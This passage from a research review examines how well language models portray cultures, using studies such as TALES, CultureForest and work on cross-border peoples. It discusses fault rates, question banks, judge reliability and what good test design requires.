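| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people there prefer tea |
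| Oversimplification | The food includes "Kolkata fish curry" | Kolkata has many fish dishes, each with its own name |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic error | The narrator calls an aunt *phuphaji* | The word means an uncle, the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | A school bus conductor hands a pupil a ticket | School buses don't use tickets |

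Under this scheme, a story can be faulted without saying anything false. Plenty of South Indians drink filter coffee, but the reader complained that the story presented it as universal. One participant said of such details, "I would say the writer is not from India."

The categories also overlap. In one story, a character goes to the local temple and meets its priest, Father Thomas. The researchers count this as a logical error, but it could equally count as a cultural one, since a priest with that name would belong to a church. The total number of faults is therefore more reliable than the number in any one category.

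### What 5.42 faults per story includes

For the main study, the researchers hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages, all native speakers of the local language. Each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language. The 12 prompts included a visit to a local market, a tourist's stay with a family and a young person torn between a tradition and a personal wish. The annotators highlighted each fault, chose a category for it and explained it. They also rated how relatable each story was.

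Annotators marked 2,925 faults in 540 stories, an average of 5.42 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one. These faults include spelling, grammar and plot problems, so the 88% is not the share of stories that get the culture wrong. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in English, but they averaged 0.8 per story, so at most 80% of the English stories can contain one. In the nine Indian languages with the least text online, they averaged 0.4 per story, so at most 40% of those stories can.

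Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more faults in total than English ones, and stories in the nine other languages, such as Telugu and Urdu, had about four times as many. Most of the increase came from language errors. Clumsy Odia is a failure for an Odia reader, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knows about life in Odisha.

Bhagat and colleagues say these languages had fewer cultural inaccuracies because the stories contained fewer culturally specific items to get wrong. That can explain only part of the difference, since the median story in the nine languages had 11 fewer items than the median English one, a drop of roughly 15%, while cultural inaccuracies fell by half. Annotators may also have paid less attention to customs because they were busy marking bad grammar.

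Town size had a smaller effect. The median story set in a town of under 100,000 people had one more fault than the median story set in a city of over a million. The researchers measure such differences with Cliff's delta, which compares every story in one group with every story in the other:

delta = share of pairs in which the first story has more faults − share in which it has fewer

The delta was 0.21 for small towns against large cities and 0.48 for the nine languages against English. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most in the small-town stories, which suggests that models have less knowledge of small places. If the cause had been that small-town readers received more stories in difficult languages, language errors should have increased most.

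### Fewer faults or fewer details

Ranking the models by faults per story would put Llama 3.3 first.

| Model | Faults per story | Culturally specific items per story | Share of items misused | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
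| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made few mistakes partly because its stories had only about half as many culturally specific items as Gemini's. It misused those items almost twice as often, and readers found Gemini's stories clearly more relatable. A model could bring its fault count close to zero by leaving such items out, but Bhagat and colleagues treat omission as a separate failure, alongside misrepresentation. Across all the stories, the rank correlation between faults and relatability was only −0.27, so how relatable readers found a story depended mostly on other things.

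The share of items misused is a fairer measure, but it is also rough. GPT-4.1 listed the items one category at a time, so it may have counted some twice, such as a ritual dish under both food and social practices. The percentages also seem to include errors of grammar and plot, because they are close to the number of all marked faults divided by the number of all items (for Gemini, 3.9 ÷ 87.1 is 4.5%). If so, the share of cultural details that Gemini got wrong is lower than 4.5%.

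A large number of items also doesn't make a story culturally rich. *TALES* uses the count as a proxy for richness, but *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. When the researchers removed the cultural markers from stories written for different nationalities, the remaining texts had more word sequences in common. The models seem to have reused the same plots and changed the names and dishes. A story written this way could contain 80 correct items without describing the life of anyone in particular.

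Some omissions can be seen only across many stories. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, collected 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They compared the castes and religions in the stories with census figures. General castes, which India's affirmative-action schemes do not cover, make up about 20% of the population of Uttar Pradesh, but they appeared in 84% of the wedding stories set there when the prompt asked for the main characters' caste. Showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "a different story" reduced that share to 42%.

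Hindus were over-represented in all four states. Marriages between caste groups were far more common in the stories than in real life, roughly as if the model had picked each partner's caste independently. A wedding between two General-caste Hindus is ordinary, so a reader in Uttar Pradesh could find no fault in any one of these stories and would see who is left out only by looking at the whole collection.

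### From marked faults to 1,683 questions

Bhagat and colleagues also used the annotations to test whether the models lacked the knowledge to get the details right. They gave an OpenAI model each story, the marked phrase, its category and the annotator's comment, and had it write a question that makes sense without the story. For example, one story placed a statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur, at the Polo Ground. The annotator objected that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the resulting question was where in Manipur the statue is.

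Clichés were harder to turn into questions. One story included the claim that a complex *kolam*, a South Indian floor drawing, meant that the woman of the house was educated. The resulting question asks which of two sentences about *kolam* is a cliché.

Sixty-one people then checked whether each question was valid, had a single answer, involved culture and was paired with the right answer. They rewrote or discarded questions that failed. The final bank has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. Since each fault was supposed to produce one question, the bank covers at most 58% of the 2,925 faults. Faults without a single agreed correction were the most likely to be left out.

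The researchers asked each model every question five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers against the key. The table also gives each model's accuracy on the questions that came from faults in its own stories.

| Model | English, all questions | English, own faults | Indian languages, all questions | Indian languages, own faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
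| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Average | 76.9% | 76.3% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

Bhagat and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the faults, and that models often fail to apply their knowledge when they write.

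### Faults in details the models knew

Models can answer 77% of English questions correctly and still produce faults in 88% of stories, because each question tests a single fact while a story contains dozens of details. One error is enough to count a story among the 88%.

Gemini misused 4.5% of about 87 items per story. If each item had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 98% of its stories would contain a fault (1 − 0.955⁸⁷), even though it handled more than 95% of the details correctly. The result hardly depends on how GPT-4.1 counted the items, because halving the count would double the error rate per item. Gemini's rate of correct details is higher than its 86.3% on the English questions, but the comparison isn't fair, because a model can fill a story with things it knows well, while every question concerns a detail that some model got wrong.

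Faults are not independent. The annotators found none in 12% of stories, but if faults were independent, an average of 5.42 per story would leave fewer than 1% of stories without any (e^−5.42 is about 0.004). Differences between languages, or between strict and lenient annotators, would produce this pattern.

One error may also lead to another. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) asked 16 small open models for five facts at a time. After three wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next one was right fell from 45% to 24%. But half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, so a run of errors may just mean that the model didn't know the topic. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that errors in long answers spread, but only weakly and over a short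 distance. If errors cluster, the 98% would be somewhat lower, but most stories would still contain a fault.

The fault rate per story therefore can't show that models fail to use knowledge they have. Their accuracy on questions about their own faults is much better evidence. If missing knowledge led a model to put the statue in the wrong place, the model should also get the question about the statue's location wrong. Yet in English, the models were about as accurate on questions about their own faults (76.3%) as on the whole question bank (76.9%).

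Gemini is the main exception, with a drop of 8.3 points. Its remaining mistakes may concern harder details, as Bhagat and colleagues suggest for both closed models. The drop could also be chance, because an even split would give each model only about 95 English questions, for a margin of error of about eight points.

The questions make the task easier because they point to the doubtful detail. In one story, *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, is served at a wedding feast in Odisha. To avoid the mistake, the model would have had to notice by itself that *pakhala* doesn't belong there. The question asks which of three dishes people typically don't serve at wedding feasts, which reveals that one of them is out of place. Models do much worse when they have to find the doubtful details themselves. The model judges in *JuICE*, for example, missed over half the errors.

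Guessing has a smaller effect on the scores. Of the 568 English questions, 80 are true-or-false and 165 are multiple-choice, and the published multiple-choice examples have two or three options. If all 165 have three options, random guessing would give a score of about 17% ((80 × ½ + 165 × ⅓) ÷ 568 = 0.167). Correcting for this lowers the English average from 77% to about 72%.

Doubtful answer keys, by contrast, may make the scores understate what models know. When two people checked the same question, they agreed 68.5% of the time on whether it had only one answer and 82.2% of the time on whether the given answer was correct. The checkers were supposed to repair or remove bad questions, but some probably remained among those that only one person checked. A model that gives a second correct answer to such a question gets no credit.

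For English, then, models could usually supply the right detail when asked directly, at least for the faults that could be turned into questions. They may be able to use this knowledge in a story but not check each of 87 details as they write.

The case is much weaker for Indian languages, where models gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions about faults in their own stories. Aya got 63.5% wrong. Missing knowledge or trouble understanding the question could explain many of those faults.

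A matched test on non-cultural facts also supports the limited version. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked models for the same 3,000 facts one at a time and in groups of five. For roughly a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and the mistake was usually in the longer answer. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact in a group to 30% for the fifth. Longer answers therefore reduce accuracy to some extent, although the models tested were small (at most 12 billion parameters), and a model writing a story isn't asked for facts one by one.

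The bank in *TALES* contains only details that models got wrong, so models' scores on these can't be compared with their scores on details they got right in the same stories. If a model scored 95% on the details it had used correctly and 76% on those it had got wrong, gaps in knowledge would explain more of the faults than the present results suggest.

### Stories for five African communities

The August 2026 study *Toward Cultural Alignment*, which compared model judges with African readers, also recorded what those readers objected to. Nineteen people from five communities read 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes. Seven models wrote the stories, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which Bhagat and colleagues had also tested. All were in English except those for the Xichangana community in Mozambique, which were in Portuguese.

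Many of the faults resemble those in the Indian stories. One story described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food. *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in stories for three non-Zimbabwean communities. The Portuguese in a Mozambican story sounded Brazilian.

The readers also described two problems that have no category of their own in *TALES*. One is forced insertion, as when a single Kikuyu name appeared in a story whose other details came from elsewhere. The other is omission. An AmaXhosa reader said that someone from any culture could have told one of the stories. Readers can't highlight missing details, and this problem emerged when they discussed the stories in groups.

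The study makes omissions easier to detect because readers also marked the passages that did fit their community and scored each story out of 100. The table divides the number of marked passages by the number of readers and stories.

| Community | Average score | Fitting passages, per reader and story | Passages that didn't fit, per reader and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
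| Luo | 65.6 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | 14.0 | 2.4 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

The Xichangana stories scored less than half as high on average as the AmaXhosa and Hausa ones, although readers found about as much that didn't fit in all three. The Xichangana stories also had the fewest passages that readers recognised as part of their own culture, which suggests that much of the difference in scores came from what the stories left out. The pictures don't explain the low score, because Xichangana readers marked fewer faults in them than AmaXhosa or Hausa readers did. But different people scored each community's stories, and the Xichangana stories were in a different language, so the comparison is only suggestive.

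Each African story had two to six readers, so the study can also measure how much readers agree about faults, which *TALES* cannot do with one reader per story. They agreed surprisingly little. Only 181 (19%) of the 937 distinct passages marked as not fitting were marked by more than one person. A looser rule that allowed for partly overlapping passages gave 17%. If Indian readers differ as much, a second annotator might have marked quite different faults in the same story. The averages for the six models are more reliable, because each draws on about 90 annotators.

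The African readers agreed more on how well a story fitted their community overall. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between individual readers' scores was 0.81 for Hausa and between 0.60 and 0.63 for Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu. It was 0.33 for Xichangana, partly because nearly all the stories scored badly, so their scores differed little.

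## Whether one kind of test predicts another: paired questions and narratives

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) used questions planned in advance, whereas those in *TALES* came from faults in finished stories. Sun, Chen and Jiang gave models yes/no questions about facts and, separately, open prompts on the same subjects. The study covers nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. It counts a portrayal as biased when the model writes about one of these peoples as if they belonged to only one country.

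### Nine peoples on both sides of a border

One of the nine is the Dai, who share related languages, Buddhist traditions and a water festival with people in Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. The lead author compiled a reference sheet on each people from published research, and reviewers with ties to the community or knowledge of the region checked it. The researchers then wrote 11 open prompts per people, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people", and paired each with a yes/no question about a documented link across the border. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered everything in both English and Chinese, which gave 396 pairs of answers (9 peoples × 11 prompts × 2 models × 2 languages).

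In one pair, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but denied any connection in its open answer. Other failures were omissions. For example, DeepSeek's Chinese answer about the Wa described them at length as a Chinese minority but never mentioned Wa State in Myanmar.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet, gave each open answer 1 to 3 points on four aspects, for a total of 4 to 12.

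| Aspect | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ties across the border | No mention | Explicit description |
| Identity | A fixed category | Mixed or changing identity is legitimate |
| Cultural continuity | The groups appear unrelated | The groups have shared origins |
| Subject of the account | A nation-state | The community |

Factual accuracy doesn't affect the score, so an answer can be entirely true and still get 4. To check the judge, one qualified annotator from each community scored 16 answers, 144 in all. Agreement between the judge and the annotators was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The annotators used the same scoring guide and reference sheets, so the agreement shows that the judge applied the guide much as a person would, but not that the guide captures what people in these communities care about.

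The researchers also sorted the weak answers into five patterns of single-nation framing, and 130 of the 396 answers (32.8%) fitted at least one. The rate ranged from 10.1% for GPT-5.1's English answers to 62.6% for DeepSeek's Chinese ones. Chinese prompts produced more single-nation framing than English prompts in both models, and also in the three models the researchers tested as a check, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

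This framing may partly reflect a reasonable reading of the prompt. All nine peoples are official minorities in China, and "Dai" is the name of the Chinese category. Someone who asks in Chinese who the Dai are may well want an answer about China. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the language effect may partly come from this official category.

### How much the null result shows

If missing knowledge caused the single-nation accounts, open answers should score higher where the model passed the yes/no question. They averaged 8.50 where it passed and 8.35 where it failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.696). In the three additional models, they averaged 8.45 where the model passed and 8.79 where it failed (p = 0.466). Sun and colleagues conclude that the single-nation accounts are not mainly due to missing knowledge.

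The models failed only 80 of the 396 questions, so the comparison is imprecise. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6, and the true effect of knowing the fact could be anywhere from a drop of almost 0.5 points to a gain of almost 0.8. GPT-5.1 averaged only about 1 point more than DeepSeek overall, so by that standard the range rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. GPT-5.1 failed just 18 questions, so its own averages (8.99 and 8.59) are weak evidence.

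The yes/no questions also separate knowledge from ignorance poorly. A model passes by confirming a link, so one that tends to say "yes" will pass without knowing anything. When the researchers asked each question three times, 16% of the combinations of model, language and question didn't produce the same clear answer every time. For DeepSeek in Chinese, the figure was 28%. Each misclassified answer brings the two groups' averages closer together. The fact in question is also only a small part of what the score measures, so a model that wrongly denies that two peoples share a festival can still write a history that extends across the border.

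The counts are stronger evidence than the averages. There were 130 single-nation answers but only 80 failed questions, so in at least 50 cases the model had confirmed the link when asked directly. DeepSeek in Chinese had done so for at least 30 of its 62 single-nation answers. Unless most of those confirmations were lucky guesses, ignorance of the tested fact can't explain these single-nation answers.

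GPT-5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek on both kinds of test. It passed 91% of its questions and averaged 8.95 for its open answers, while DeepSeek passed 69% and averaged 7.98. Within each model, however, passing a question did not clearly go with a better open answer about the same fact. Two models are also far too few to establish convergent validity.

### Knowing a norm and reasoning from it: CultureForest

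*CultureForest* (2026) tests 19 model versions on the same customs in three formats. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions and draw on the Cultural Atlas, as NormAd does. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and people checked them.

Each question depends on three norms. In one question, a young Afghan man at a family party in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. The norms are to use the right hand, to avoid physical affection with the opposite sex in front of people one doesn't know well, and not to wink. In each wrong option he breaks one norm, by offering his left hand, touching her shoulder or winking. In the correct option, he puts his right hand on his chest and greets her from a distance.

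In the easy format, the model picks the best option. In the medium format, it judges each option separately and must get all four right. In the hard format, it is given no options and describes how he should greet her. A small model trained for this classifies the answer as satisfying, violating or neutral towards each norm. Scores in the hard format run from −100 to 100, so they aren't percentages.

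| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 31% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 52% | 56 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92% | 51% | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 4% | 35 |

As with CulturalBench, the all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the drop from easy to medium. If errors were independent, 85% accuracy on single options would be enough to produce GPT-5.2's score of 53%. Some options are also debatable. For example, the full norm on touching allows friendly contact with relatives inside the home, where the party takes place. A model that accepts the hand on the shoulder isn't plainly wrong, though it could still identify the greeting from a distance as safer.

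The researchers didn't report how well one format predicts another, but this can be calculated from their results. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two formats rank the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Formats | All 19 versions | The 14 larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Easy and hard | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| Medium and hard | 0.71 | 0.44 |

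Across all 19 versions, each format predicts the others moderately well, mainly because small models do badly on every format. Among the 14 larger models, the easy score does not predict the hard score. OpenAI o3 had the lowest easy score and the highest hard score, while Llama 3.3 had the second-highest easy score and the second-lowest hard score. One reason is that the 14 easy scores all lie within 5 points of each other, so they barely distinguish the models. With only 14 versions, even the 0.44 could be due to chance.

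#### Whether the model holds the norm

The researchers tested each norm directly to separate knowledge of the norms from their use. A model counted as holding a norm only if it labelled the norm true and its opposite false, so a model that labelled every statement true would fail. They then compared each model's medium-format accuracy on questions where it held at least two of the three norms with its accuracy on the rest.

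The larger models were more accurate where they held the norms, so knowledge predicted judgement. But GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the leading models although it held the fewest norms. Holding the norms made almost no difference to accuracy in the smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, but began to matter at 4 billion.

*CultureForest* concludes that the main bottleneck is now how models use knowledge. The comparison can't fully establish this, since a model may know two of the norms and still misjudge an option only because it doesn't know the third. In a cleaner test, the researchers put all three norms in the prompt. Every model became more accurate, and the leading models improved by similar amounts, so their ranking stayed much the same. If differences in knowledge had caused the ranking, supplying the norms should have brought the models closer together.

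#### Free answers that leave the norm out

When models wrote freely, they hardly ever broke a norm. For norms that people should never violate, 66.0% of GPT-5.2's answers satisfied the norm, 33.5% were neutral and 0.5% violated it. Its lost points therefore came almost entirely from neutral answers, which didn't address the norm.

This may not be a fault, since good advice on greeting a cousin doesn't have to include a warning against winking. The scoring takes off half a point for a neutral answer and a full point for a violation. If neutral answers counted as zero, GPT-5.2 would get about 65 out of 100 on these norms instead of 49. The researchers tried other penalties and found that the models' ranking stayed the same, so the choice of penalty mainly affects how large the gap looks.

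### Survey values and generated text

A survey and a story are less alike than two questions about the same norm. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) examined whether models write similar texts for countries with similar values. They had six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, write children's stories on 35 topics and explanations of 345 topics for people of 193 nationalities. In a typical prompt, they asked for a story about honesty for a Japanese child.

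The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same nationality. Explanations of politics for Indians mentioned the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, and those for Germans mentioned the Bundestag. Differences in the stories included names such as Raj and Hans.

To compare texts with values, the researchers took one country at a time and ranked the others twice, once by how many word sequences their texts shared with its texts and once by how close their survey answers were. Suppose the texts for Japan are most like those for South Korea, then Brazil, then Kenya, but the order by values is Brazil, Kenya, South Korea. The rankings agree on one pair (Brazil before Kenya) and disagree on two. Kendall's tau, the measure they used, is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

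tau = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33

Bhatt and Diaz averaged this over all the countries. The typical correlation was slightly above zero with values from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, and slightly below zero with 249 questions from the World Values Survey. They conclude that tests of values and tests of generated text don't correlate.

Their results don't support such a broad conclusion. The values came from surveys of people, and no model answered a survey question, so the study can't show whether a model's survey score predicts its stories. Counting shared words is also a poor way to detect values. Two stories with the same moral look different if one hero is called Raj and the other Hans, and stories for Spain and Mexico may look alike because both have a character called María. The study does show that a researcher can't use closeness on a values survey to predict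 which countries' texts will use similar words.

More direct comparisons also show weak links between tests. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated values correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of corresponding actions, and another in which correlations with donation choices were below 0.3. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that values from questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended conversations.

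The questionnaires themselves may be the problem, because a score that mostly reflects a habit of agreeing will not predict behaviour, whatever values the model has. *GYROval* describes a study of 56 models that compared responses to statements of a trait with responses to statements of its opposite. People who agree with one kind tend to reject the other, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were positive, at 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

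### Four explanations for the gaps

A model that does well on one kind of test and badly on another may lack knowledge, fail to apply it or follow a competing default. The gap may also come from how the tests are scored, and each of these explanations predicts different results.

| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model fails the direct question too, and supplying the fact corrects the text |
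| Failure to apply knowledge | The model passes the direct question, and a reminder or time to reason corrects the text |
| A competing default | The errors lean in one direction, and a clear cue to the right culture corrects them |
| Differences in scoring | The gap changes with the judge or the marking rule, although the answers stay the same |

Missing knowledge is clearly part of the cause. In CultureForest, larger models judged better when they knew the norms, and in *TALES*, models wrongly answered about 40% of the Indian-language questions about their own errors. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested got one yes/no question about the Lahu wrong in both languages. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the 50 or more single-nation accounts from models that had confirmed the link, or the English results in *TALES*.

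**Failure to apply knowledge** fits those cases better, though the evidence on remedies is mixed. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) tested ten models on four sets of questions about norms, asking first for a verdict alone and then for a verdict with an explanation. Asking for an explanation raised the average F1 across the answer labels from 0.67 to 0.74, as one would expect if the models had knowledge they weren't using. In CultureForest, however, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason before it answered lowered its medium score from 53% to 49% and its hard score from 48% to 45%. Reasoning may not help if nothing directs the model to the relevant custom.

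The best explanation for why the prompt's language matters so much is that a default answer competes with what the model knows. Sun and colleagues' open prompts covered the same topics in both languages, but every model gave more single-nation accounts in Chinese. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, replaced the answer with official language about minority policy. Ignorance alone would not produce errors that lean so consistently in one direction.

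*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that named a culture with questions in the local language that didn't, and found a gap in performance. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, was enough to direct a model to that culture, so the knowledge was present but needed a cue. Cues don't always work, though. In CAMeL, sentences about Arab life had little effect on the older models. Sun and colleagues didn't try prompting models to consider both sides of the border, which would have tested this explanation directly.

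**Differences in scoring** affect every comparison that involves free text. In *SPLIT* (2026), model judges rated the cultural grounding of 300 replies in English and Ukrainian, and their ratings correlated with people's at −0.095, no better than chance. No knowledge test could predict such ratings, however good the replies were. The large gap in CAB-Igbo shrank when a more lenient judge graded the answers. NormAd's unanswerable stories lower a model's score regardless of its cultural knowledge.

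Scoring can't explain all of these results, though. The CAB-Igbo gap stayed above 50 points even under the lenient judge. Sun and colleagues used a judge that agreed fairly well with people, and found the same pattern when they tested other models with a different judge.

These causes can also act together. A model that has learned little about a custom is probably more likely to fall back on a default, so evidence for one explanation rarely rules out the others.

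### What a proper test would need

None of these studies properly tests whether knowledge questions, norm judgements and open generation agree. CultureForest comes closest, but all three of its formats are about the right conduct in a given situation.

#### The same facts in matched formats

Most comparisons change the content along with the format, so a low correlation between two tests may only mean that a model knows more about one topic than another, such as food than funerals. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on different datasets and tested each one on cultural knowledge, values and norms. For Mistral 7B in Japanese, datasets whose examples were more alike in meaning went with lower scores on a knowledge test (a correlation of −0.68) but higher scores on a values test (0.74). Training may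 therefore affect the two kinds of score in opposite ways. But this result comes from about ten datasets, is among the strongest of many correlations, and compares tests with different content.

A matched test would follow one custom through every format. Take the shared platter at a Kashmiri wedding:

1. The model labels a statement of the custom and its opposite as true or false.
2. It answers a question about how the guests eat, without options.
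3. It judges whether a guest who asks for a separate plate has behaved acceptably.
4. It writes a scene in which the guests sit down to eat, and a reader marks the custom as right, wrong or absent.

Marking absence separately matters because leaving a custom out is different from getting it wrong, as CultureForest's neutral answers show. Variations on the scene could then show whether the model lacked the knowledge or didn't apply it. If a reminder to check the seating corrects the scene, the model knew the custom but wasn't applying it. If the scene is corrected only when the prompt states the custom, the model probably didn't know it. Human readers would need to mark at least a sample, because a difference between formats could otherwise just be an error by the judge.

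#### Reliable scores

Noise in either test hides agreement between them. Psychologists estimate the loss with a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here runs from 0 to 1. If the true correlation between two tests is 0.8 but their reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, a researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.49. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore argue that researchers should establish reliability before they interpret a model's cultural position. The weak links between stated values and behaviour may partly reflect unreliable surveys.

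#### Many models, and a test that isn't about culture

A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more if many of the models are closely related. Adding small models is an easy way to reach that number, but the correlation may then reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows that size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that the abilities inferred by standard statistical methods tend to be size under another name. CultureForest's correlations have the same weakness, since most of the agreement disappears without the five small models.

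Researchers can check for this by giving the same models a test unrelated to culture, such as mathematics. Suppose scores for cultural knowledge and for stories have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with mathematics. The correlation that remains after allowing for mathematics is:

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17

An apparently strong link between two cultural tests would then mostly reflect general ability. If their correlation with mathematics were only 0.3, a correlation of about 0.67 between them would remain after controlling for mathematics, which would be good evidence that the tests share something specific to culture.

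### Proposals for combined measures

Some researchers want to report several scores side by side. Vo and Koyejo had GPT-5 grade models' explanations from 0 to 1 on whether they covered the relevant norm, reflected the particular subgroup, interpreted a symbol correctly and made coherent sense of the situation. On NormAd's stories, all ten models scored only 0.40 to 0.55 for covering the norm, so a correct verdict often came with an incomplete reason. GPT-5's grades correlated with people's at 0.72 to 0.81.

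The models' profiles differed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.30 for coherence, while Qwen3-235B scored 0.81. Vo and Koyejo infer that the four measures capture independent abilities, but they applied each measure to a different dataset. A low score could therefore result from the dataset rather than from a lack of the ability. To show independence, they would have to apply all four measures to the same answers.

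In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) propose a broader scheme in which a model should first recognise that a request depends on culture, then work out which culture is relevant, and then respond with accurate, varied and socially appropriate content. For example, whether it is polite to leave food on a plate depends on the country, so a model that doesn't know where the user is should say so or ask. The researchers recommend both direct questions, which isolate what a model knows, and realistic requests, which show how often it fails in use.

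Dev and colleagues also reject a single overall score. A model with 90 for knowledge and 50 for stories has the same average as one with 70 for both, but a quiz company would prefer the first and a publisher the second. They would weight the scores according to the model's purpose. For example, a developer launching a product in one country could give less weight to worldwide variety. To put different tests on a common scale, they suggest counting the expected errors per fixed number of requests, or how many requests a model handles before its first error.

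The framework is a proposal and has no results for any model yet, so it is still unknown whether the capabilities it distinguishes are separate in practice. Its error counts would also have the same problems as the tests they come from. For example, an answer that omits a custom could count as an error, a success or neither, and CultureForest's scores show how much this choice can affect results.
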